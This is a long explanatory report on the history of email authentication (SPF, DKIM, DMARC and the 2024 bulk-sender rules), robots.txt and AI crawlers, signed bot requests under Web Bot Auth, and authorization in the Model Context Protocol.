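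SPF records can also fail without any change by their owners. A company that uses outside mail services includes those services' records in its own, and SPF allows at most ten DNS lookups per check. CircleID's *Your SPF Record Can Break Without Anyone Touching It* gives the example of a company that uses all ten on Salesforce, Freshdesk and Microsoft 365. If Salesforce adds one lookup, the company's staff mail fails SPF, although it can still pass DMARC through a DKIM signature. In the article's sample of 55,106 mail domains, about one in eight valid records needed eight to ten lookups.

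### Yahoo and the mailing lists

Few domain owners set a *reject* policy while they were free to decide. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found a valid DMARC record at 4.6% of a million popular domains and a *reject* policy at 0.6%. Owners who chose *reject* risked losing genuine mail, and gained protection only at providers that honoured the policy.

In April 2014, when fraudsters were sending mail in the names of its users, Yahoo took the risk of changing its DMARC policy from *none* to *reject*. The new policy asked every other provider to refuse mail from a yahoo.com address that Yahoo had not authenticated. By then, providers that applied DMARC held 85% of American mailboxes and 60% of mailboxes worldwide, according to Bird's *Yahoo's Bold Move Changing DMARC Policy from Report to Reject*.

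John Levine, who later co-edited the revised standard, noticed the change when mail providers refused many messages from his church mailing list. His CircleID article *Yahoo Addresses a Security Problem by Breaking Every Mailing List* (2014) explains the cause. When a Yahoo user writes to a list, the list's server sends each subscriber a copy, with its own address in the envelope to collect error reports. SPF therefore passes for the list's domain and not for yahoo.com. The server often adds a footer or a subject tag, which breaks Yahoo's DKIM signature. The message then fails DMARC, although nobody has forged anything. Gmail, Hotmail and Comcast refused such messages, and list software that counts refusals could then unsubscribe innocent subscribers who used those providers.

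Yahoo probably expected its DMARC policy to disrupt mailing lists. Dave Crocker, an engineer who knew of Yahoo's part in developing DMARC, called the policy an informed corporate choice in *Yahoo DMARC breakage* (2014). In *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists*, Grooten (2014) thought that too few people probably still used lists to outweigh the abuse. A Yahoo executive wrote that the attackers "were nearly stopped in their tracks", but Yahoo's statement gave no figures. *Yahoo to Expand Use of Strict DMARC Policy* (2015), from the group that promotes DMARC, mentions only millions of blocked messages. AOL adopted the same policy later in the month that Yahoo did.

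Levine argued that Yahoo could have refused forged Yahoo mail at its own servers without affecting anyone else. That would have protected Yahoo's users, but not their friends at Gmail, who would still have received forged mail in their names. The policy protected both groups, but mailing list operators, who had no say in it, had to fix the problems it caused. Their software now commonly replaces the author's address in the From line with one at the list's domain, so subscribers can't always see the author's address or reply to the author directly. Engineers have tried for a decade to make this unnecessary, but no method has become widely used.

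The IETF formed a working group in August 2014 to deal with the damage. The group published a revised DMARC, in three documents, on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). The revision is on the IETF's formal standards track, whereas the 2015 version was informational and did not come from an IETF group. The new version advises domains whose users post to mailing lists not to publish *reject*. It also forbids receivers from refusing a message solely because the domain's policy is *reject*. Without other evidence, they must treat the message as if the policy were *quarantine*.

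Herr and Levine concede that few receivers make such allowances and that their advice is unlikely to change this. The IETF cannot penalize a mailbox provider that ignores the rule. The group also considered dropping SPF from DMARC, but could not agree.

### The rules for bulk senders

In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced requirements for anyone sending mail to their users, to take effect in February 2024. The table gives Gmail's version, from Google's *Email sender guidelines*.

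| Requirement | All senders | Senders of 5,000 or more messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| SPF and DKIM | At least one | Both |
| DMARC record | Recommended | Required, but *none* is enough |
| Domain in the From line matches SPF or DKIM | Not listed | Required for direct mail |
| Encrypted connection | Required | Required |
| Share of messages that users report as spam | Below 0.3% | Below 0.3% |
| One-click unsubscribe | Not listed | Required for marketing |

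Google counts messages sent to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours toward the threshold, adding together those from a domain and all its subdomains. A company that sends 2,500 from its main domain and 2,500 from a subdomain reaches it. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a sender that reaches it once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Google also advises keeping spam reports below 0.1%. For a company sending 5,000 messages a day, 0.1% is five complaints and 0.3% is fifteen.

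Gmail exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from the matching requirement, so its rules avoid repeating the harm of 2014. They also accept a DMARC policy of *none*, which lets a company comply in minutes without risking its mail. Domain owners therefore have to publish a record but do not have to ask mailbox providers to reject forged messages.

Google tightened enforcement in steps, as it did with Chrome's warnings about insecure websites. Bulk senders first received temporary errors that identified the fault, and from April 2024 Gmail rejected a share of the mail that broke the rules, according to Verkh's *Best Practices*, a guide for senders. Microsoft announced similar requirements on 2 April 2025 and began rejecting non-compliant mail on 5 May. In November 2025 Google said it was "ramping up" enforcement, with both temporary and permanent rejections.

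Penalties still depend on the fault. If SPF, DKIM or alignment fails, Gmail may slow the mail, refuse it or put it in the spam folder. For a missing DMARC record or unsubscribe link, Google's table of penalties lists only the loss of help with delivery problems, although Gmail also has an error code for slowing mail from domains without a DMARC record. The guidelines don't include figures for how much spam or forgery the rules have stopped.

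### Records without refusal

The rules led domain owners to publish DMARC records. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found that the share of the 1.8 million most popular domains with valid records rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 52.1% in early 2026. EasyDMARC sells DMARC services, but other measurements also show a rise. Using daily DNS data collected by the University of Twente and its partners, Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (2026) found that adoption rose abruptly when the 2024 rules arrived.

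Enforcement, meaning a policy of *quarantine* or *reject*, is much rarer. The largest scan, DMARCguard's *DMARC enforcement gap* (2026), covered 5.5 million domains in February 2026. Smaller samples cover company domains (McCabe's *DMARC Has Been Public Since 2012*, 2026) and very popular domains (CircleID's *Publishing DMARC Is Not the Same as Operating It*). An academic study, *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026), examined 129 organizations in March. Some percentages in the table are calculated from published counts.

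| Sample in 2026 | Publish DMARC | Enforce it | Enforcing share of publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million domains (DMARCguard) | 30.4% | 12.8% | 42% |
| Top million domains (Berezin) | About 46% | About 22% | 47% |
| 67,336 company domains (McCabe) | 54.9% | 31.5% | 57% |
| 99,310 popular domains (CircleID) | 58.1% | 37.2% | 64% |
| 129 French maritime organizations | 71% | 40% | 56% |

The samples differ mainly in which domains they include. DMARCguard's long list contains many little-visited sites, some of which may never send email. Fraudsters can forge the names of domains that send no email too, and the owners of those domains could publish *reject* without losing any mail. No academic study in the table matches DMARCguard's scale, but it found SPF at 56.0% of domains, close to the 56.5% that Czybik and colleagues measured independently in 2023.

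McCabe thinks owners stay at *none* because they can't identify all the senders in their aggregate reports. This is plausible, but it can't explain the third of domains at *none* in the CircleID sample that never asked for reports. Berezin found that 58,064 domains published exactly the same minimal record, with a policy of *none* and no reporting address, and another 32,682 published it without the final semicolon. Together they make up a fifth of all DMARC publishers in the top million. Their owners seem to have copied a starter record to satisfy the rule and done nothing more. The share of publishers that enforce fell by 0.44 percentage points in the month before Berezin's July snapshot.

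### What passes the checks

DMARC establishes that the owner of a domain authorized a message. A spammer can register a domain, set up all three checks and send spam that passes them. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) found that 10.4% of phishing messages sent to companies in January 2020 passed DMARC, while fewer than half of the clean messages did. Authentication was the least useful kind of evidence for telling phishing from clean mail. The bulk rules have probably made a failure more suspicious since then, because more honest senders now pass, but fraudsters can still pass easily.

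The checks let providers judge senders by domain, a steadier identity than the network addresses on blocklists. Gmail can link complaints to an authenticated domain. It also limits how much a new sender can deliver at first, so a spammer who registers a new domain has to pay the fee and then wait before sending in bulk.

Fraudsters can also avoid the bank's domain by writing from bank-alerts.example, or by putting "Your Bank" in the display name beside an unrelated address. Some mail apps show only the display name. DMARC does not cover either trick. It also does not help when someone takes over a real account, because the mail then comes from the right servers with a valid signature.

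These methods are common in business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to get a payment. DMARC Report (2026), citing the FBI, puts reported losses from it at $3.05 billion in 2025. That total includes every method of deception, so it does not show how much of the loss DMARC could have prevented.

### Small mail servers

Critics argue that strict rules favour the companies that write them. Berezin found that the share of popular mail-receiving domains using their own servers fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. By then, Google received mail for 21.8% of the domains and Microsoft for 16.8%, while the next largest provider had 1.9%. The comparison with 2016 is rough because the source list of domains changed in 2022. But Ruohonen's *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020) found about 24% of domains using Google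 or Microsoft, compared with 38.6% in Berezin's 2026 snapshot. Berezin used the stricter definition, so the growth in the two companies' share is probably real.

A reader who runs two small servers for family domains replied to Berezin that Gmail usually marked their mail as spam and Hotmail claimed the server was on a blocklist. The reader hesitated to adopt *quarantine* for fear of making delivery worse. This is one person's account, but Berezin also says anyone setting up a new server in 2026 will have trouble getting its mail accepted at scale.

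The sender rules explain little of the shift to Google and Microsoft, which was well under way before 2024, at roughly two percentage points a year. The strictest requirements apply only to senders of more than 5,000 messages a day. A family server needs just SPF or DKIM, which are free but take time to set up. Google's business customers must meet the same requirements when they write to personal Gmail accounts.

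Small operators have a stronger complaint about the filters that run alongside the published rules. A server's mail can pass every check and still land in the spam folder because of a reputation score the server's owner can't see. Microsoft's blocklist is usually internal, according to Berezin, and requests for removal sometimes get no answer. Google offers help with delivery problems only to bulk senders that meet all its requirements, according to its FAQ, so a family server that sends 20 messages a day does not qualify.

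## robots.txt, AI crawlers and signed requests, 1994 to 2026

Gmail can refuse a message from a domain that fails its checks, but robots.txt, the web's oldest rule for crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically), leaves compliance to the crawler. In 1994 crawlers were overwhelming a site run by Martijn Koster. *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* recounts how Koster proposed the file, other webmasters contributed to it, and search engines adopted it. It remained an informal standard until the IETF published it as RFC 9309 in 2022. In July 2025, 94% of 12 million websites had a robots.txt file, according to *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025).

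### How a crawler reads the file

Suppose a newspaper publishes this text at news.example/robots.txt:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/2026/
```

*RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, sets out how a crawler should use robots.txt. The crawler downloads the file and looks for the group of rules under its own name. If there is none, it follows the group marked with an asterisk. It compares each rule in the group with the beginning of the page's address, and the longest matching rule applies. If no rule matches, the crawler may fetch the page.

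| Crawler | Page | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI's training crawler) | /sport.html | Disallowed |
| ExampleBot | /archive/2019/may.html | Disallowed |
| ExampleBot | /archive/2026/may.html | Allowed, because the longer rule wins |
| ExampleBot | /drafts/budget.html | Allowed, because it has its own group and skips the asterisk group |
| Any other | /drafts/budget.html | Disallowed |

A crawler may fetch everything if the server reports that robots.txt doesn't exist, but it must treat everything as off limits if the server fails with an error.

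The site only publishes the file. The crawler chooses its own name, makes the comparison and acts on the result. A crawler can get different rules by giving a false name, or none by never downloading the file. Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and tell site owners who need to control access to use a real security measure, such as a login. They also warn that listing a path reveals it, so anyone who opens the newspaper's file can see where the drafts are.

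### Why search engines complied

Search engines had little to gain by ignoring robots.txt. Sites mostly wanted to be found, and many of the pages they asked crawlers to skip, such as shopping baskets and endless calendars, were useless as search results. Search engines had more to lose if they were caught. Only a few companies ran the crawlers that mattered, so a site owner could usually tell which one was misbehaving and block its network addresses. No law required compliance, but search engines needed pages and sites needed visitors, so each could hurt the other by withdrawing.

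Crawler operators other than search engines had less reason to obey robots.txt. The Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages, said in 2017 that rules written for search engines did not suit an archive, and began to ignore some of them.

### How AI crawlers changed the bargain

AI companies collect web pages to train their models, and their assistants also fetch pages to answer questions, often leaving readers with no reason to visit the site. In June 2025 Cloudflare, a company whose servers stand between many websites and their visitors, compared the number of pages AI companies fetched with the number of visitors they sent back. According to heise online's *Obituary* for robots.txt, the ratio was 1,700 to 1 in one case and 73,000 to 1 for Anthropic. These ratios probably overstate the imbalance, because visits from a chatbot's mobile app often arrive without a record of where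 they came from, but the undercount would have to be enormous for sites to be getting as many visitors per page fetched as they once did.

Sites also pay to serve pages to crawlers. The repair site iFixit received a million visits from Anthropic's crawlers in 24 hours, nearly 12 a second. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 bots made 57.5% of the web page requests that Cloudflare measured. Three months earlier, Cloudflare's chief executive had predicted that bots would not make more than half of requests until the end of 2027.

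Site owners responded by adding rules to robots.txt. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal to replace the file, AI crawlers faced almost no restrictions in April 2023, but by April 2024 restrictions covered more than 5% of the text in large training collections and more than a quarter of the text from the best-maintained sites. By July 2025, almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites had rules for GPTBot.

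Withholding pages works less well against an AI company than it did against a search engine. Losing one site barely affects a model trained on billions of pages, and an assistant can often answer from another site's report of the same event. Blocking may also reduce a publisher's own traffic. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). The publishers chose whether to block, so other differences between those who did and those who didn't may explain part of the loss.

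### Who obeys the file

TollBit, a company that charges bots for access to publishers' sites, counts how often AI bots fetch pages that robots.txt disallows. TollBit (2025) reported that these fetches rose from 3.3% of AI bot requests at the end of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday, a trade magazine, reported that the share was 30% by the last quarter of 2025.

TollBit has a commercial interest in high numbers. The share it reports can rise because more sites forbid more bots, even if no bot changes its behaviour. TollBit also counts every request for a disallowed page, including those from companies that openly decline to apply robots.txt. For the first half of 2026 it published a different measure, in which about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified on European sites had reached disallowed pages. Comparing that figure with the earlier ones can't show a fall.

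The dispute is mainly about fetchers, which load a page when someone asks an assistant a question. In December 2025, OpenAI removed its promise that its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, would obey robots.txt, and it now states that the rules may not apply because a person started the request. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, takes the same position, and Google states that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic states that all three of its bots obey robots.txt. TollBit recorded ChatGPT-User on disallowed pages at nearly half of the European sites that disallowed it.

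Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested fetchers directly between September and November 2026. They set up two websites, only one of them behind Cloudflare, and asked each company's model questions about their pages. Each page address included a tag for the company being tested, so the researchers could trace requests to that company whatever name the fetcher used.

| Company | Name the fetcher gave | Did it read robots.txt? | Requests per question (median) |
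|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | No | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Yes, within the hour before 99.9% of page requests | 1 |
| xAI | A Safari or Chrome browser on a Mac | None that could be traced to it | 6 |

The test sites allowed all crawlers, so the experiment shows which bots read robots.txt, not which would have broken a ban. But a fetcher that never reads the file can't follow it. The result also matches what OpenAI and Anthropic publish about themselves.

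There is a reasonable argument for OpenAI's position. Anna's browser doesn't check robots.txt when she opens a newspaper, and OpenAI could claim the same freedom for an assistant that opens the page at her request. Chen and colleagues point out that RFC 9309 sets rules for crawlers and doesn't address fetches that a user triggers. But they also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI kept the pages they fetched and used the stored copies to answer other customers' questions, which a browser doesn't do. A fetcher that uses Anna's page to answer a stranger an hour later is working partly as a search engine, and the newspaper's log records only one visit.

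Crawlers that collect pages in bulk have a better but mixed record. The 2024 version of *Somesite I Used To Crawl* reported tests on the researchers' own servers in which most AI companies respected robots.txt, while some AI apps and crawlers, including Meta's, did not. In August 2025 Cloudflare documented more deliberate noncompliance by Perplexity, which was using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler.

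### What courts have said

Ziff Davis, an American publisher of technology and games sites, argued that OpenAI broke the law by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files. US copyright law forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a protected work. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025, ruling that the files no more controlled access than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn (MLex, *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access*, 2025).

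Stein's second reason, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) summarizes it, was that circumvention requires an affirmative act, and a crawler that disregards a request has not broken through anything. Ziff Davis asked to add allegations about industry practice and OpenAI's treatment of the files, but Stein refused because the new claim would also fail, according to the opinion published in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein on robots.txt* (2025).

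This is one trial court's reading of one statute. The court did not decide whether OpenAI could lawfully copy the articles, and other copyright claims in the case went ahead. Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, identifies breach of contract as the other main theory for site owners. A publisher suing for breach would probably have to show that the crawler's operator knew of the site's terms and accepted them, which is hard when a program simply downloads a public page.

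European law gives files like robots.txt more weight. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies mine text they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved that right, which owners of online content can do by machine-readable means. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commits companies that sign it to follow robots.txt when they collect training data, but not when they fetch a page to answer a user's question.

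Some people oppose making robots.txt binding. Brewster Kahle, who founded the Internet Archive, wrote to an IETF mailing list in July 2025 under the heading *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*. A binding file would constrain archivists and researchers as well as AI companies.

### Two privacy signals with the same design

Like robots.txt, Do Not Track relied on voluntary compliance, but the request went from browsers to websites. Developed around 2010, it added the line `DNT: 1` to each request a browser sent, to signal that the user did not want to be tracked across sites. The World Wide Web Consortium, the web standards body, formed a group in 2011 to define compliance, but advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates could not agree. When Microsoft turned the signal on by default in 2012, advertisers argued that it no longer expressed a user's choice. Yahoo stopped honouring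 it in 2014, the group closed in 2019, and Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in early 2025. A California law had required websites only to disclose how they responded to the signal, so a site could comply by stating that it ignored it.

Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is almost identical to Do Not Track. The browser adds the header `Sec-GPC: 1` to its requests, which asks the site not to sell or share the user's data. But California's privacy regulations require covered businesses to treat the signal as a valid opt-out, and Colorado, Connecticut and several other states have similar rules. In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. The threat of such cases gives companies a reason to respond that they didn't have with Do Not Track.

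The comparison suggests that a law could make robots.txt effective without changing it, but enforcement would be harder than for Global Privacy Control. A regulator can visit a shop's website with that signal on and watch which trackers load. A newspaper that finds unwanted requests in its log has to prove whose crawler sent them, and a crawler that poses as a browser leaves little evidence.

### New preferences and network blocking

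A site can use robots.txt to allow OpenAI's search crawler and disallow GPTBot, because the two have separate names. But robots.txt can't specify how a crawler may use a page after fetching it, so a site can't permit search and refuse AI training when one crawler collects pages for both. The IETF set up the AI Preferences group to define terms for such choices. The group is not creating a way to enforce them, and its minutes include a comparison of the work to robots.txt. Its first attempt at final agreement failed, and by March 2026 the chairs had removed many of the disputed terms from the vocabulary, according to IETF (2026) minutes. *AI Preference Vocabulary*, the August draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), still carries a notice that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus. A companion draft on attaching the preferences to web pages has expired.

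*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a study of startup websites, describes Cloudflare's Content Signals Policy, which adds a line to robots.txt stating separate preferences for search, AI answers and training. Like the rest of robots.txt, this line is only a request, but Cloudflare can enforce it by blocking crawlers before their requests reach sites on its network, which more than 20% of web domains use.

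In July 2026 Cloudflare sorted AI bots into three main types: search, training, and agents acting for a person in real time. Since 15 September, for domains that join its network, it has blocked training and agent bots by default on pages with advertisements but still allowed search bots. A crawler that serves several purposes gets the strictest rule that applies, so a customer who blocks training also blocks Googlebot unless they opt out. Unlike robots.txt, this rule puts pressure on Google to separate its crawlers.

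*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested blocking services and found that blocking crawlers is stronger than asking them to stay away. But blocking requires evidence of who is sending a request, and the usual evidence is poor. Anyone can copy a crawler's name. Network addresses are harder to fake, but xAI's fetcher used 7,774 of them for 8,286 requests, from about 1,260 networks. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of these requests by hand and found that only 38 came from hosting companies. Many of the rest came from networks that also serve ordinary customers, so a site that blocked them would turn readers away. Email administrators had faced the same choice when spammers moved to hijacked home computers.

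### Signing each request

Under the proposed Web Bot Auth, a crawler or agent signs its requests, much as a mail server signs messages with DKIM, to give sites better evidence of who sent them. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an IETF working-group draft, describes the current design. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

Suppose Anna's assistant, run by assistant.example, fetches an article from news.example. The request might look like this, with placeholders for the key's identifier and the signature:

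```
GET /archive/2026/may.html HTTP/1.1
Host: news.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
  "signature-agent";key="sig");created=1796460000;
  expires=1796460300;keyid="ba3e64";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:YWJj:
```

The assistant's company signs in three steps.

1. It generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and publishes the public one at a fixed address on assistant.example.
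2. For this request it assembles a short text containing the name of the site, the method (GET), the path of the page, its own address, and the times at which the signature starts and stops being valid. Here they are five minutes apart.
3. It signs that text with the private key and sends the signature along with a list of what it covers.

The newspaper's server, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, then checks the request.

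1. It reads the address in the Signature-Agent line and downloads the public keys from there over HTTPS, unless it has a recent copy. The site's certificate ties the keys to the domain.
2. It picks the key that matches the identifier, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and tests the signature and the times.
3. It records the request as verified, invalid or, if it could not get the key, unverified.
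4. It applies the newspaper's own policy, which might be to allow the request, slow it down or refuse it.

A valid signature proves that someone holding assistant.example's key signed this text. It doesn't prove that the company is honest or that Anna asked for the article, and it doesn't settle whether the newspaper has to serve the page. Meunier and Major leave delegation, the question of whom an agent is acting for, to other specifications.

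The design's security also depends on how carefully operators use it. If an operator signs only the site's name and not the page, anyone who captures the request can reuse its signature for any page on that site until the signature expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. If a thief steals the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its site, but each checker may go on accepting the key until its stored copy expires.

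An operator whose address gets a bad reputation can also easily start again under a new domain, and Meunier and Major concede that the protocol isn't designed to stop this. It is meant for honest bots that want sites to recognize them. A dishonest bot can leave its requests unsigned and pose as a browser. Mailbox providers could eventually demand authentication from every sender, but a website can't refuse every unsigned request, because people's browsers don't sign theirs either. Web Bot Auth therefore lets a site reward bots that identify themselves, but the site still needs older methods to catch those that don't.

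A signed name could also make robots.txt more precise. An IETF draft, *Signature-Agent for Robot Exclusion Protocol* (2025), would let a site address rules to a crawler's verified domain instead of a name that anyone can copy. The bot could still ignore the rules, but the site could check whether it had followed them.

### Who would decide which bots may read the web

Critics of these measures fear that a few infrastructure companies will decide who may read the web. Cloudflare helps write the standard, classifies the bots, sets the defaults and runs the servers that turn bots away. Under its July policy it blocks bots by default unless it has verified them, and it describes the loss of trusted status across its network as "a deterrent with teeth". One company's decision could close a fifth of the web to a new search engine, a university researcher or a small archive, much as Gmail and Microsoft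 sometimes reject mail from small servers.

Meunier and Major's design addresses part of this. It has no central registry, so any operator can publish a key on its own domain without permission. A site can check signatures itself or leave the work to a company like Cloudflare, and sets its own policy either way. The draft provides no way for one site to share its opinion of a bot with another. It also states that a missing signature is not evidence against the sender. Small crawlers now have to get their network addresses onto lists kept by large companies, and signatures could make them less dependent on those lists.

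That reply holds for the protocol but not for the defaults around it. Most people leave defaults alone, and a newspaper that never opens its Cloudflare settings has adopted Cloudflare's judgment about which bots to admit. No technical standard can fix this, because a site may lawfully refuse anyone and may hire another company to do so. The companies that do the blocking could publish their criteria, tell blocked operators why they were blocked, and hear appeals. Competition between these companies would also help, provided a bot that had proved its identity to one could use the same signature with the others.

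## The Model Context Protocol: authorization added after launch, 2024 to 2026

A signed web request can show a newspaper which company's agent wants an article. When an agent reads someone's email or books a train for them, the service also needs to know whose account the agent may use and what it may do there. MCP had no authorization rules when Anthropic released it in November 2024. Its maintainers added them over the next 20 months, while the protocol was spreading fast. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026. The internet took about two decades to reach that many hosts. In July, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of the MCP software kits above 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so this is not a count of users.

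### How an agent calls a tool

The host is the application a person uses, such as a desktop assistant. A client inside the host manages the connections to servers. A server is a separate program that offers tools, which are operations an agent can request, such as searching a timetable.

Anna asks her assistant to find her train booking for Friday and look for an earlier train. The assistant uses two MCP servers. One is a small program on her laptop that searches her documents. The railway runs the other at mcp.rail.example. A call to the railway's server goes like this:

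1. The client requests the server's list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
2. The host gives this list to the AI model together with Anna's question.
3. The model chooses the tool `find_trains` and fills in the inputs. It can't contact the server itself, so it writes out its choice for the host.
4. The host may ask Anna to approve the call. The client then sends it.
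5. The server checks whether this client may make the call, searches the timetable and returns the result.
6. The host adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model answers Anna or calls another tool.

In the July 2026 version of the protocol, the message in step 4 looks roughly like this, leaving out a block of details about the client:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.rail.example
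Authorization: Bearer ANNAS-ACCESS-TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: find_trains

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_trains",
  "arguments": {"from": "Paris", "to": "Lyon",
                "date": "2026-12-11"}}}
```

The document search uses the same kind of messages but a different connection.

| | Local server | Remote server |
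|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The host, by running a command from its settings | The railway |
| How messages travel | Through the program's standard input and output, the text channels every program has | Over HTTP |
| What limits access | The rights the program has on Anna's laptop | An access token, a fixed key or nothing |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) exempts local servers from its authorization rules because they run on the same machine as the host. Under its working draft on authorization, these servers should take any credentials they need from their environment, the settings the operating system passes to a program. A remote server receives requests from strangers, so it has to decide which to accept.

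### OAuth and the token's audience

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. MCP uses version 2.1. The maintainers' post on client registration, on the Model Context Protocol blog, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, describe the steps:

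1. The client calls the railway's server without a token. The server refuses with the code 401 and points to its authorization server, the system that logs users in and issues tokens.
2. The client opens the authorization server's page in Anna's browser. The request identifies the client, the MCP server it wants to use, the permissions it needs and a callback address for the reply.
3. Anna logs in, sees which program is asking for access, and approves.
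4. The authorization server sends her browser to the callback address with a short-lived code.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It also has to present a random secret whose hash it sent in step 2, so that a thief who has only the code can't use it.
6. The client attaches the token to every later call.

Many authorization servers issue tokens as a signed list of fields. Anna's might contain these:

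| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | login.rail.example | The authorization server that issued the token |
| sub | anna-4821 | The account it gives access to |
| client_id | assistant.example/client.json | The program that may use it |
| aud | mcp.rail.example | The audience, the only server that should accept it |
| scope | trains:read | The assistant may search trains and read bookings, but not buy |
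| exp | 10:40 on 5 December 2026 | When it stops working |

Anyone who holds this token can use it, so it needs to name its audience, the server it is meant for. The railway's login system might also issue tokens for a partner hotel's server, which receives one when Anna looks for a room. If that token named no audience, a dishonest hotel operator could present it to the railway's server and read her bookings. The railway's server rejects a token that names the hotel as its audience.

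For this to work, the client has to specify which server the token is for, the authorization server has to record that in the token, and the MCP server has to check it. MCP's rules require the client and MCP server steps, but Model Context Protocol (2026) security guidance notes that the protection applies only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". Zuplo, which sells software for managing connections between programs, describes authorization servers that ignore the client's request and issue tokens marked as intended for themselves. An MCP server that follows the rules then has to reject legitimate users, which gives its operator a reason to turn off the check.

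MCP also forbids servers from passing a client's token on to another service. If the railway's server needs to contact a payment company for Anna, it has to get a separate token.

### Five versions in 20 months

Anthropic designed the first version of MCP mainly to connect an assistant to tools on the same machine, where a login had little purpose. Once companies began running MCP servers on the internet, the maintainers had to add authorization checks to a protocol already in use.

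| Version | Change to authorization | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No framework | |
| March 2025 | Framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Remote servers had no common way to check callers |
| June 2025 | Separate authorization servers, and tokens for one named server | A malicious server could obtain tokens that worked elsewhere |
| November 2025 | New way for clients to identify themselves | Anyone could register a client under any name |
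| July 2026 | Old registration method deprecated, and clients must check who issued a reply | A client could send a login code to the wrong authorization server |

The Model Context Protocol's March 2025 changelog lists the new authorization framework first among its major changes. The framework made each MCP server act as its own authorization server. Houlé called this a problem in *Announcing OAuth 2.1 support in the Grafbase MCP server*. A team that wanted to offer a single tool would also have had to run a system for logging users in and issuing tokens. According to the protocol's June 2025 changelog, the next version made MCP servers responsible only for checking tokens, so a company could use the login system it already had. It also required clients to name the server they wanted a token for.

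Client registration took longer to fix. A company normally registers with a login provider by hand before adding a "log in with" button to its website. But MCP users can paste the address of any server into any client, so developers cannot register their clients in advance with every authorization server. The March 2025 version therefore recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which a program sends its name and callback address to an open registration page and immediately receives an identifier.

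The maintainers' post lists the drawbacks of this method. Strangers can write to the authorization server's database, which grows without limit. If Anna installs the assistant on two computers, it appears as two unrelated programs. A malicious program can also register under a well-known name, and Anna may grant it access when she sees that name on the approval page.

Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, proposed the replacement. The client's identifier becomes a web address, such as assistant.example/client.json, where the developer publishes the client's name and callback addresses. The authorization server downloads this document when Anna logs in. Control of the domain proves the client's identity, as it does in DKIM and signed crawler requests. An impostor can publish a document on another domain but can't alter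 the one at assistant.example, and Anna may notice the difference if the approval page shows the domain.

This is weaker for desktop programs, which usually receive the login code at an address on the user's machine. A malicious program on Anna's laptop could use the assistant's identifier and wait for the code at the same local address. The maintainers suggest that the developer's servers could issue a signed statement that each copy of a program is genuine, and that operating systems might one day do the same.

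The July 2026 version formally deprecated the old method and, according to its changelog, also requires clients to check the issuer of a login reply. A client that uses many authorization servers can lose track of which one answered, and a malicious server can exploit this to obtain a code that an honest one issued. A reply can now include the issuer's address, which the client must compare with the one it expected before it sends the code anywhere. But authorization servers only "should" include the address, so the check protects users only where servers have chosen to support it. If a reply lacks the address, the client rejects it only when the server has announced that it always sends one. According to the working draft, a later version is expected to make the address mandatory.

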